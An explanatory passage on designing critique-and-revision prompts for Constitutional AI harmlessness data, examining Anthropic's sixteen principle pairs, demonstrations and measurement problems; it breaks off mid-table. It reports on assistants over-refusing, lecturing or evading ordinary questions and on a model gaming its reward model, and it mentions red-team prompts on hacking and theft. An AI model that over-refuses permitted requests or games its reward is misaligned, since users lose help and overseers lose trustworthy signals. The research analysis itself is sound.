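# Designing critique and revision prompts for harmlessness rewriting

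## What critique-and-revision rewriting is

Critique-and-revision rewriting is a way of making safety training data for large language models. A model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer, and then rewrites the answer to remove the harm. Developers train a model on the rewritten answers so that it learns to answer that way from the start. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where it was the first stage of a longer training process. Researchers elsewhere have since copied it, tried it on much smaller models and changed its instructions.

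The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers train the chatbot towards the kind of answer the workers preferred. This typically takes tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues point out that developers often keep these labels private, and that nobody could summarise the combined effect of so many labels even if they were public. A developer who changes the definition of harm also has to collect labels again. By contrast, a person can read and edit a short list of written rules.

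Anthropic did not use human judgements of which answer was more harmful, but crowdworkers still wrote 42,496 of its harmful prompts, and people still labelled answers for helpfulness.

Anthropic also wanted to get rid of bare refusals. Its earlier assistant, trained on human harm labels, answered the question "Why are prisons full of Black and Brown people?" with "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the assistant overgeneralized. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. A rewritten answer can explain a refusal or, as in one of Anthropic's samples, point a would-be shoplifter to a food bank.

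That second motive continues in later work. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes the line between complying and refusing as a brittle training target and replaces it with a reward for answers that are as helpful as safety allows. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places such work in a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives.

### The loop

The loop starts with a helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. A model with safety training would often refuse, leaving nothing to rewrite. The developer gives the helpful-only model a red-team prompt, written to draw out a harmful answer. In Bai and colleagues' example, a person asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack.

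The developer's script then adds a critique request, a fixed instruction to find fault with the response. Here it tells the model to identify how its last answer is harmful and to look for several other faults, including illegality. The model writes that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, the script adds a revision request, which asks for a new version without the harmful content or any of the other faults. In the new version, the model calls the hack an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

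The script then throws away the first answer, the critique and both requests. It keeps the wifi question and the new answer as one training pair, as if the model had replied that way the first time.

The pair has the same form as the original question and answer, so it can go through the loop again. Each pass is a round, and the untouched first answer counts as round 0. A critique request and its matching revision request together make up a principle, aimed at some kind of harm, and the whole written set of principles is the constitution. Anthropic wrote sixteen principles for this stage. In pseudocode:

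```
make_pairs(red_team_prompts, constitution, demonstrations,
           rounds, choose_principle):

    pairs = []
    for prompt in red_team_prompts:
        response = model(prompt)                        # round 0
        for r in 1 .. rounds:
            p = choose_principle(constitution, prompt, response)
            critique = model(demonstrations, prompt, response,
                             p.critique_request)
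            response = model(demonstrations, prompt, response,
                             p.critique_request, critique,
                             p.revision_request)
            pairs.append(prompt, response)              # critique dropped
    return pairs
```

Bai and colleagues set `rounds` to 4 and had `choose_principle` pick a principle at random each time. In their main pipeline, the model critiques its answer before rewriting it, which produces critiqued revisions. Without the critique step, the model rewrites its answer immediately, which produces a direct revision.

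Small differences between versions of the loop can make their results hard to compare. The code above keeps the revision from every round, as Anthropic did, but a developer could keep only the last. It also carries only the latest answer forward. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead kept every earlier request and answer in the model's context, so a fourth round in their experiment starts from a much longer text than one in Anthropic's.

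A developer building the loop makes four choices. The first is how to word the critique and revision requests. The second is whether to pick each round's principle at random or to suit the response. The third is whether to include worked examples of a critique and a revision in the prompt. Anthropic added some because its model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged. The fourth is how many rounds to run, which depends partly on the compute available. Anthropic ran the loop on 182,831 red-team prompts, and at that scale each extra round of critique and revision means generating about 366,000 more pieces of text.

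### From rewritten answers to a trained model

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses, here the revisions. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, rather than the helpful-only model that had written the answers. It also mixed ordinary helpful answers into the training data to keep the new model as useful as possible.

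The rejected first draft can also be used for training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while a reference copy limits how far the trained model drifts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning that needs no separate reward model. The critique-and-revision loop already produces such pairs. In an example from Hugging Face's recipe *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a user asks about stealing an iPhone from a shop. The revision, a warning that this is wrong and illegal, becomes the preferred answer, and the original list of tips becomes the rejected one.

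### Training data and live answers

The same kind of loop can also run while a user waits for a reply. Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR-SAFE*, built a version for mental health support. One model drafts a reply, and a second checks it against a clinical scoring scheme for counselling, then either approves it or returns it with feedback for revision. They tested the system on simulated help-seekers, without fine-tuning the drafting model.

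Correcting live answers does not change the model itself. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods that work on a model's output only refine what the model was already inclined to write. When another user makes the same request, the model produces the same harmful draft, which has to be corrected again.

The distinction matters because much of the evidence about prompt wording and the number of rounds comes from experiments without training. Lee and colleagues ran up to four rounds of direct revision and scored the resulting text. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran one round of critique and revision on four small models and counted the harmful answers that remained. Such experiments are inexpensive to run and give direct evidence of the rewritten text's quality, but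 they don't test whether a model becomes safer by imitating that text.

A fault that is trivial in any single answer can do damage when a model learns from thousands of answers like it. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) trained Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on its own revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. A user who saw one such answer would hardly care, but the trained model began ending its answers with the same polite sentences over and over. Zhang attributed this repetition to the emojis, which is plausible but untested, since Zhang did not retrain the model on cleaned text.

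Chacón Menke and Phan found that some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. In a live system, the result of a bad critique may go straight to the user, whereas a developer making training data has time to filter it out. Bai and colleagues wanted diverse revisions to help the reinforcement learning stage that followed, but a user who sees a single reply doesn't benefit from that diversity.

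### How researchers measure the result

Four measures turn up repeatedly in this research, and each can improve for reasons that have little to do with safety or helpfulness.

A preference model is trained on people's comparisons between responses, and it gives higher scores to responses it predicts people will prefer. Bai and colleagues scored their revisions this way, but warned that the scores become less reliable at high values, where later revisions tend to fall. The scores also reflect the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. Anthropic had asked workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, and the researchers thought this had probably led one of their preference models to reward evasiveness. A higher score from such a model could mean that an answer is safer or only that it is more evasive.

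Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer, so it depends on who or what judges the answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic evaluators over the same responses from two models and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator put the rates at 4.2% and 5.0%. One evaluator looked only for stock refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a successful attack. This test suits rewriting poorly, because a good revision may explain its objection without using a stock phrase. OpenAI's moderation classifier mistakenly flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

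The choice of prompts also affects the rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparisons can be misleading because of judge errors and mismatches between a test's prompts and the harms it is meant to cover. A drop in the rate within a single study that uses the same prompts and judge throughout is therefore better evidence than a difference in rates between two studies.

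A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure helpfulness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common measure, MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as coding, roleplay and the humanities. A strong language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. None of the categories concerns safety, so a model that has started to refuse innocent questions about medicines or locks might still score as well as before.

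The grader also has weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, with its default instructions, accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials. When they padded answers by restating the lists in them, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judge models preferred longer answers, a Claude model leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Safety training can easily change the length of a model's answers, which may shift their grades even if the answers are no more or less useful.

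The last measure is the toxicity classifier, a small model that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores of two classifiers. Their example shows the limits of this approach. One revision of a sentence fragment in which the narrator punches a child lowers the score from 0.9751 to 0.0013, but the narrator still punches the child in the revised sentence, which then talks about fear and vulnerability.

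The training data for these classifiers may partly explain this. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the original version of Detoxify, one of the pair, was trained on comments from Wikipedia talk pages. Insults between editors are very different from dangerous advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Perspective API, another widely used classifier, wrongly flags some African American Vernacular English and may miss implied hatred. Polite instructions for poisoning someone could receive a very low toxicity score.

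## The sixteen instruction pairs Anthropic wrote in 2022

The wifi example used one of sixteen instruction pairs. Bai and colleagues printed all sixteen in an appendix and said they had selected them "in a fairly ad hoc manner for research purposes". They contrasted them with the more careful rules behind Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from the same year, and hoped that a larger group of stakeholders would redevelop the principles. The text shows signs of haste, such as "precedings" for "preceding" and "controversal" for "controversial".

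The wording still matters because other developers reused it. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, includes a list called *PRINCIPLES* that reproduces all sixteen pairs almost word for word. It labels seven of them "harmful1" to "harmful7", a sign of how repetitive the set is.

The table condenses the pairs, in Anthropic's order. "It" is the assistant's latest response.

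| Pair | Critique request | Form of the critique request | Revision request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify specific ways it is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal | Presumes harm | Remove all content with any of these seven faults |
| 2 | Explain ways it may harm the human or others, for example by encouraging crime or through social bias | Presumes harm | Remove all harmful content, including anything dangerous, illegal or biased |
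| 3 | Identify all ways it is harmful, unethical or socially biased, and say how to improve it | Presumes harm | Remove such content and move the conversation in a positive direction |
| 4 | Identify specific ways it is harmful, and point out potential harm in the human's messages | Presumes harm | Remove harmful content and politely point out the human's harmful assumptions |
| 5 | Discuss whether it is in any way insensitive, sexist, racist or socially inappropriate | Open question | Remove such content |
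| 6 | Discuss whether anything in it could come across as offensive or harmful, and if possible point out the human's harmful assumptions | Open question | Remove offensive and harmful content and politely address problematic assumptions |
| 7 | Give the strongest argument that it has any of the seven faults in pair 1 | Strongest case | Remove content with six of those faults |
| 8 | Say whether anything in it may be unsuitable for young children and, if so, how to revise it | Open question | Make it more age-appropriate |
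| 9 | Think about whether the human drew out anything derogatory, toxic, racist, sexist or harmful, and discuss what the assistant should have said | Open question | Remove all harmful content, especially of these kinds |
| 10 | Discuss whether it gave advice that may encourage illegal or dangerous activity | Open question | Refrain from legally questionable or dangerous advice |
| 11 | Discuss ways it may be controversial or objectionable by commonsense moral standards | Presumes harm | If possible, make it less so |
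| 12 | Discuss whether the human is baiting the assistant, and whether the bait worked | Open question | Refrain from saying anything harmful |
| 13 | Say whether it sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist, and argue as strongly as possible for how it could improve | Comparison | Make it more like what such a person would say |
| 14 | Note any misogyny or gender bias, and give the strongest argument for a misogynistic reading | Strongest case | Leave no trace of misogyny or gender bias |
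| 15 | Identify any help with crime, and consider the strongest argument that it might encourage crime | Strongest case | Avoid assisting with criminal plans or activities |
| 16 | Critique it and identify anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal | Presumes harm | Remove all such content |

### What the critique requests assume

Six critique requests (pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 11 and 16) assume that the response has a fault. The one in the wifi example is typical. It begins "Identify specific ways", so a model can't follow it literally and also report that the response is fine. Pairs 2 and 11 ask how a response "may be" harmful or objectionable, which sounds milder but makes a fault easier to find, since almost any answer may offend someone. Pair 16 asks for "anything" harmful, so a model could truthfully reply that there was nothing, though the opening word "Critique" encourages it to find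 fault.

The assumption is usually right for a first draft, because a helpful-only model wrote it in response to a question meant to draw out harm. But Anthropic used the same sixteen pairs in all four rounds, and Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. From the second round on, the model is often asked to find faults in an answer that has few left.

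Six other requests (pairs 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12) ask a question that can be answered no, so the model can say that a sound response is sound. The wording still slightly favors finding fault. Pair 5 asks whether the response is "in any way" insensitive, which is a hard test to pass. Pair 9 asks whether the human drew out something derogatory, then tells the model to discuss what the assistant should have said instead, even if the answer is no. Pair 8 avoids this by adding "If so".

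Pairs 7, 14 and 15 call for the strongest argument against the response, which may help catch subtle harms that a quick verdict would miss. But a model can write such an argument about a blameless answer without disobeying or lying, and when it reads its critique before rewriting, nothing in the prompt indicates that the argument was one-sided. Pair 14 is the oddest because it has the model note whether the response was misogynistic, then requires the best argument that it was, even if the model has just found no misogyny.

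Pair 13 instructs the model to compare the response with what a sensitive friend or therapist might say, and to make the strongest case for improving it. It doesn't mention harm. No response can fully meet this standard, because it could always be warmer. Even a correct and harmless explanation of how a lock works would fail. But this pair is also the most likely to turn a curt refusal into something a distressed person could use.

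Bai and colleagues did not compare these forms with one another. The clearest evidence that such wording matters comes from tasks with right answers. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. One set of prompts told the model to "find problems" and improve its answer. A second, balanced set asked it to check whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and a third, neutral set used neither word. GPT-4 averaged 89.09% before the review. Its average fell to 80.52% with the fault-finding prompts and 86.66% with the balanced ones, and rose slightly to 89.65% with the neutral ones. In one example, a model had correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems, it responded that snakes also live in forests and changed its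 answer to "tropical forest".

The balanced prompts are the closest match to Anthropic's "Discuss whether", and even they lowered GPT-4's score by more than two points. The effect depends on the model, though, since Mistral 7B, a small open model, did slightly better after all three kinds of review. Liu and colleagues also changed the wording of the critique and the final request together, so there is no way to tell from their results which change lowered the scores.

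Asking for a repair can have a similar effect. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs, some correct and some with bugs, and asked whether each met its specification. On a standard set of Python problems, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when asked for a fix as well. The other models changed less, and two of them rejected fewer correct programs when they had to explain. Across all the models, 48.2% of the mistaken rejections rested on a broad claim of faulty logic, often without a counterexample, and 14.1% on a requirement the model had made up. Four of Anthropic's critique requests (pairs 3, 8, 9 and 13) also ask for improvements along with the faults.

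These results don't transfer directly to rewriting for harmlessness. Breaking a working program is a clear loss, but there are many sensible replies to a would-be shoplifter, and needlessly replacing one with another may do no harm. Strictness can also reduce the number of missed faults. GPT-4o approved 2.44% of the buggy programs with the yes-or-no prompt and none when it had to explain its verdict. A developer whose first drafts are mostly harmful might reasonably accept some invented faults in return for fewer missed ones, though this tradeoff gets worse with every round because fewer real faults remain.

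Anthropic's sample shows both outcomes. A person asks how to steal from a grocery store, the model gives tips, and the first revision instead advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this reply "perfect", and the second revision barely changes it, so the model could approve a response. The third critique faults the reply for not pointing out that theft is illegal, though it already did. The fourth, evidently prompted by pair 8, calls the talk of illegality too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation suggests a child. The fourth revision then drops the statement that theft is illegal.

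### What the revision requests change

Ten of the sixteen revision requests only ask the model to remove something (pairs 1, 2, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 and 16). If a model followed one of these literally and removed all the harmful content from an answer recommending a wifi-hacking app, nothing would remain. The revision in the wifi example also warned about privacy and legal trouble, although the request had not asked for a warning.

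None of the sixteen pairs tells the model to keep the useful part of an answer or to help with a legitimate need behind the question. Bai and colleagues still found that the revisions were rarely evasive, probably more because of the helpful-only model than because of the instructions. A developer who starts with a model that refuses readily shouldn't expect the same instructions to produce answers that are as engaged.

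The revision requests in pairs 8 and 11 are to make the answer more suitable for children and less controversial, respectively. Both are matters of degree with no natural stopping point, so an answer can become blander each time the model applies one of them. Pair 11 at least includes "if possible", the only such qualification in the sixteen revision requests.

The remaining four pairs call for new material. Pair 3 tells the model to move the conversation in a positive direction, so it can suggest an alternative, and pair 13 tells it to respond in the voice of a caring friend or therapist. Pairs 4 and 6 tell it to address the human's harmful or problematic assumptions. This suits a question like "Why are poor people so self-entitled?", where the prejudice is in the premise. It suits the wifi question less well, because that person makes a bad request but assumes little. The instruction refers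 to "any" harmful assumptions, so the model is allowed to find none, but pair 4 also suggests racism, sexism and toxicity as things to look for. A model that follows the instruction too readily could lecture people about views they never expressed.

Anthropic ran into lecturing in the reinforcement learning stage that followed. Models that trained for too long became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or padded their replies with lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". That stage had its own sixteen principles, which a model used to choose the better of two responses. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of them to discourage overreaction, and three of the published versions warn against responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. The only equivalent in the revision requests is the word "politely" in pairs 4 and 6. LangChain later added 38 pairs to the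 list, including one that asks whether a response is unnecessarily evasive.

All sixteen revision requests also call for a rewrite regardless of what the critique found. This undoes much of the benefit of an open question. A model can answer "no" to "Discuss whether the assistant provided any advice that may encourage illegal or dangerous activity" and still receive an instruction to revise the response.

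Some models can make good answers worse by revising them unnecessarily. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models play Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. After choosing a clue, each model had a chance to reconsider it. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models' scores rose, so the risk depends on the model and task. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. A developer can measure that rate with little compute before generating a whole dataset.

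More recent prompts let the model leave a response unchanged. The critique prompt in *Reflect* (2026) tells the model to mention only principles with significant gaps and to finish by stating whether the response needs revision. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) makes that decision a separate step, in which the model must choose between "REVISE" and "KEEP" and may not start rewriting. If it chooses "REVISE", the next prompt warns it against over-correcting.

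### Pairs whose halves do not match

In some pairs, the revision request doesn't match the critique request. The clearest example is pair 7, whose critique request lists seven faults, including "sexist", and whose revision request lists the same faults without that word. This is almost certainly an oversight, and LangChain's copy preserves it. It probably has little effect, because the model has the critique in its context when it rewrites, and "harmful" covers sexism anyway. It would matter more for a direct revision, where the model has only the revision request.

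The critique and revision requests in pair 12 match less closely. The critique request is mostly about whether the human is trying to bait the assistant and whether it worked, while the revision request is just for a version that says nothing harmful. If the model concludes that the human tried to bait the assistant and failed, there is nothing to revise. If it concludes that the bait worked, the critique may focus more on the human's motives than on the sentences that need to be removed.

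Under pair 8's critique request, the model suggests changes only if something in the response is unsuitable for young children, but under the revision request it writes a more age-appropriate version regardless. Pair 10's revision request is broader than its critique request. The critique covers advice that may encourage illegal or dangerous activity, while the revision should avoid anything "legally questionable", which could include ordinary information about tenancy disputes or cannabis.

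A revision request can reasonably cover more than its critique. Pair 9's critique looks for derogatory and toxic replies, and its revision request covers all harmful content, with special attention to those kinds. If the critique misses some dangerous advice, the model still has an instruction to remove it. By the same reasoning, pair 7's revision request shouldn't be narrower than its critique.

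### One pair at random, every round

Anthropic's script drew one of the sixteen pairs at random for every round of every red-team prompt. The draw did not depend on the question, the response or the pairs already drawn, so the script could apply a critique request about misogyny to a response that explained how to pick a lock. It always used each critique request with its own revision request.

Bai and colleagues said they used many pairs to emphasize different kinds of harm and to get more varied revisions. They expected more principles to increase variety but did not measure it. The number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores.

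The rule has some consequences that are easy to work out, assuming that every pair was equally likely. Over four rounds, any particular pair has about a 23% chance of appearing at least once:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^4 \approx 0.23$$

The chance that some pair repeats within a prompt's four rounds is about one in three. "Strongest argument" appears in four critique requests (pairs 7, 13, 14 and 15), so about 68% of prompts would get at least one of them. Four revision requests ask for new material, so the same share of prompts would be asked to add something at least once, and the other 32% never would.

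With 182,831 prompts and four rewrites per prompt, each of the sixteen pairs would have been used for about 45,700 rewrites. Anthropic's training data therefore probably contained tens of thousands of answers that a model had used pair 8 to try to make suitable for children, although the chatbot was also for adults.

Near-duplicates also give some concerns extra weight, which is easy to miss. Pair 16 is close to a shorter version of pair 1, and pairs 10 and 15 both deal with help in breaking the law. A developer who writes a second version of a principle for variety also doubles how often that concern comes up. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose these proportions deliberately.

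### The five demonstrations

Anthropic's model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues attributed this to confusion about its point of view. This is a serious fault because the script keeps whatever the model writes after the revision request. A remark such as "The assistant's response is harmful because it encourages theft" would go into the dataset as an answer to the user, and the model trained on it would learn to answer that way. The instructions may have added to the confusion, because every pair refers to "the assistant" in the third person, although the model reading it is that assistant.

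Bai and colleagues say they addressed the confusion by showing the model worked examples. The appendix prints five, each consisting of a conversation, a critique request, a critique, a revision request and a revision, in that order. A label precedes each of the last four parts, so the model gets five examples of the kind of text that follows each label before it reaches the live conversation. The paper gives no error rates with and without the examples.

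Four of the five demonstrations concern harm. All four use pair 4's critique request, including the error "precedings", and a shortened version of its revision request, though one leaves out "Please". In a live round, the model usually sees these demonstrations followed by a different pair. That is fine for teaching the layout, but it may also lead the model to apply pair 4's instructions in other rounds. For example, a model instructed only to remove illegal advice may start commenting on the human's assumptions too. Nobody has tested this with Anthropic's prompts.

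In the first demonstration, a person wants to burn down their house for the insurance money, and the assistant suggests how. The critique begins by saying that arson is dangerous and illegal "and should be condoned". The writer must have meant "condemned", or left out a "not". The slip probably did no harm. The rest of the critique lists what the assistant did wrong and the revision advises against arson, so the model had plenty of context to infer the intended meaning, and the critique never becomes training data. Still, demonstrations need especially careful proofreading, because one error can remain in the prompt used to generate an entire dataset. The critique also overlooks the insurance fraud.

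The revision in that demonstration opens with an apology for having agreed to help. The apology makes sense because the assistant agreed in an earlier message that remains in the conversation. A model that copied the apology into a conversation with a single question would be apologizing for a draft that the script had discarded.

The second demonstration is about sexual consent. The critique correctly describes the assistant's answer as too relaxed, but also faults it for not warning against sex with children, which the question did not raise. The revision addresses only the first point. Bai and colleagues observed the same pattern in their largest model's output, where the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The demonstration may have encouraged this by showing that a revision need not act on every point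 in the critique, which is useful when critiques are overzealous.

In the third and fourth demonstrations, the response is already acceptable. One person plans to set fire to their boss's car, and the assistant talks them out of it. Another complains about poor people on welfare, and the assistant objects to the prejudice. Both critiques are positive, and both revisions copy the original response word for word, including the misspelling "Otheriwse" in the car example.

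These two examples show the model that it can find no harm and leave a response unchanged, an option missing from the instructions. The critique request is to identify specific ways in which the response is harmful, and the revision request is to rewrite it. In the examples, the critique is, in effect, that there are none, and the revision is the same text. The "perfect" verdict in the grocery store sample may result from this, though it is impossible to be sure without a comparison run.

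The approving examples are narrow, however. In both, the human says something objectionable and the assistant pushes back. The reply about welfare starts by calling the person's view "inherently biased and harmful", and the critique praises the reply as thoughtful. A model could learn from this that rebuking the user earns approval. No example shows a harmless question with a good, ordinary answer in which the critique finds no fault.

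The fifth demonstration is about truthfulness. Bai and colleagues included it for diversity and described it as a helpfulness example. The assistant explains a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit, mixing sound physics with invented details. The critique assesses how confident the model should be in each claim, and the revision drops or softens the doubtful ones. The revision request ends by telling the model to make no changes if the level of confidence is already right. It isn't one of the sixteen, but it is the only revision request in Anthropic's supervised stage that explicitly allows the model to leave a response as it is.

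LangChain built on that idea when it adapted the demonstrations. Its *examples* correct the arson critique to "should not be condoned", reduce the arson conversation to a single exchange and remove the apology. They replace both of the approving examples about harm with a sentence about kittens in the style of Yoda, where the critique ends with "No critique needed" and the revision is "No revisions needed". In the replacement code on the page for LangChain's *base* module, the model fills in a yes-or-no field for whether a critique is needed, and the program skips the revision if the answer is no.

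An explicit exit avoids generating an unneeded rewrite, but it requires more care when the output is training data. The script must detect "No revisions needed" and restore the earlier response, or it will store those three words as the model's answer to a red-team prompt. Anthropic's word-for-word copies avoid this risk because the output is always a complete answer. However, they create duplicates. Anthropic trained on the revisions from every round, so an answer copied in the second round would appear in the dataset twice.

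## What Anthropic measured over four rounds of revision

Bai and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds on each of their 182,831 red-team prompts. A pretrained model had generated 140,335 of them from a few examples, and crowdworkers had written the rest. The helpful-only model wrote 731,324 revisions and as many critiques. It ran at a sampling temperature of 1, choosing each word at random in proportion to its learned probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same prompt and instructions would usually give a different revision on a second try.

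The helpful answers in the training mix came from 135,296 human-written requests for help. The helpful-only model answered each one twice, which gave 270,592 answers. Training went through the combined data once.

Bai and colleagues describe the revisions they trained on in two incompatible ways. In the overview of their method, they say they fine-tune on "the final revised responses", but in the detailed description they use revisions "from all revisional steps". The detailed description is probably right, because they also mention models trained on everything up to and including a given round. Including all four rounds would make revisions about 73% of the training examples, with four different answers to each prompt. Including only the last round would reduce that to about 40%, and every revision would have been through all four rewrites.

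### Scores after each round

Bai and colleagues scored the original responses and the revisions with three 52-billion-parameter preference models. One was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on human comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every round, but the helpfulness score fell.

Bai and colleagues show these results only as curves, and they don't say how much each round added. The size matters because a small difference in score means very little. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, gives the formula that turns two scores, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, into the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

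$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

The predicted chance is 73% if A scores one point higher, but only 52.5% if it scores a tenth of a point higher. A curve can therefore rise at every round even if people would hardly notice the later improvements. When the researchers read the revisions, they thought that those after the first sometimes made further improvements, but that this was "less obvious by inspection".

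Some of the fall in helpfulness is desirable. Crowdworkers produced the helpfulness data by choosing the more helpful response in ordinary conversations, and a list of shoplifting tips does answer the question about shoplifting, so a model that replaces the tips with a warning should score lower. A fall after round 1 is harder to justify, because most of the harm is already gone and there is little left to gain. For example, a revision that adds a sentence of disapproval may be less useful without being any safer. All of these scores come from red-team prompts, so they don't measure whether training on the revisions would make a model worse at ordinary requests.

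Bai and colleagues tested the trained model by having crowdworkers talk with two models at once and choose between their replies at every turn. The workers judged the model trained on revisions to be more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than the assistant trained on human harm labels. It was less helpful than either. These results come from people instead of a preference model, and they are good evidence that training on revisions makes a model safer, but they don't show which rounds of revision were responsible.

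Bai and colleagues trained four models, on revisions up to round 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, but the paper gives no scores for them. Those scores would have been the most direct evidence on how many rounds are worth running.

Even that comparison would have needed care, because the model trained on four rounds had four times as many revisions to learn from as the model trained on one, and presumably the same number of helpful answers. If it had turned out safer, the reason could have been the quality of the later revisions or the larger share of safety data. A cleaner test would be to train each model on one revision per prompt, using a different round for each model.

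### Why the later gains are doubtful

Bai and colleagues advise taking the rising harmlessness scores "with a grain of salt", because preference model scores become less calibrated at higher values. A preference model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response as often as its scores predict.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the evidence for this caution. The Anthropic team tested the preference model only on pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. This is partly because good responses are harder to tell apart and have similar scores. The training data also contained few very good responses. On responses from three successively better groups of models, one preference model agreed with people 74%, 70% and 67% of the time.

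The team also split its human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. It used one model to train a chatbot and the other to check the result. The two models gave similar scores at first, but as training went on, the checking model's scores were increasingly lower than the other's.

A preference model should score the change from round 0 to round 1 accurately, since it usually compares harmful advice with a reply that declines to give it. By round 4, both answers are largely harmless and probably score near the top of the range, where the score is least reliable.

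The harmlessness data had another weakness. Workers tried to bait a chatbot into saying something harmful, then picked the more harmful of its two replies. The preference model therefore learned what to avoid, but very little about how to reply thoughtfully to a bad request. The team thought that "I can't answer that" would probably get a very good score. Some of the chatbots it trained this way recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. If later revisions became more cautious or more disapproving, that alone could have raised the harmlessness score.

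A later paper gives more reason for doubt. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many popular reward models, a broader term for models that score responses, distinguish good responses from bad ones fairly well but also give different scores to equally good responses. When asked to score answers to a prompt for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, one reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, scored −18.8.

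Viswanathan and colleagues also show that a reward model can have this fault even if it ranks every better response above every worse one. Suppose quality comes in distinct levels, and a reward model's bias shifts each score up or down by less than half the gap between adjacent levels. The bias can then never reverse the order of a better response and a worse one. But if the bias is spread evenly over that range, the scores of two equally good responses will differ by more than a tenth of the gap 81% of the time.

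Random errors of this kind can't explain Anthropic's curves, because they would mostly cancel out over many prompts. A consistent bias could explain them if the preference model gave higher scores to some feature of the wording and each round added more of it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's preference model had a similar bias.

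Anthropic's results warrant somewhat less suspicion because the worst failures happen when developers train a model to raise its score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training with Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, whose score kept climbing while its answers got worse. After one pass through the data, an AI judge preferred its answers to the starting model's in only 0.37% of comparisons. Anthropic's helpful-only model wasn't trained on harmlessness scores and was given none while revising, so it couldn't learn the scorer's weaknesses. The more realistic worry is that the revision requests happened to encourage the same kind of disapproving answer that the preference model scored highly.

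A developer could bring back the larger risk by using a preference model to pick the best of the four revisions, because the choice would often depend on small differences between high scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy among high-quality responses governs the results of training against it, and selecting revisions by score depends on the same accuracy.

### How a finished answer keeps changing

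The grocery theft sample shows how later rounds can change an individual answer. The original response suggests stealing small items when the shop is busy and being polite to the staff if caught. The table shows the answer across the four rounds.

| Round | The model's critique | States that theft is illegal | Advises against theft | Suggests food banks | Words in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
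| 0 | None | No | No | No | 94 |
| 1 | The response gives practical advice on committing a crime | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37 |
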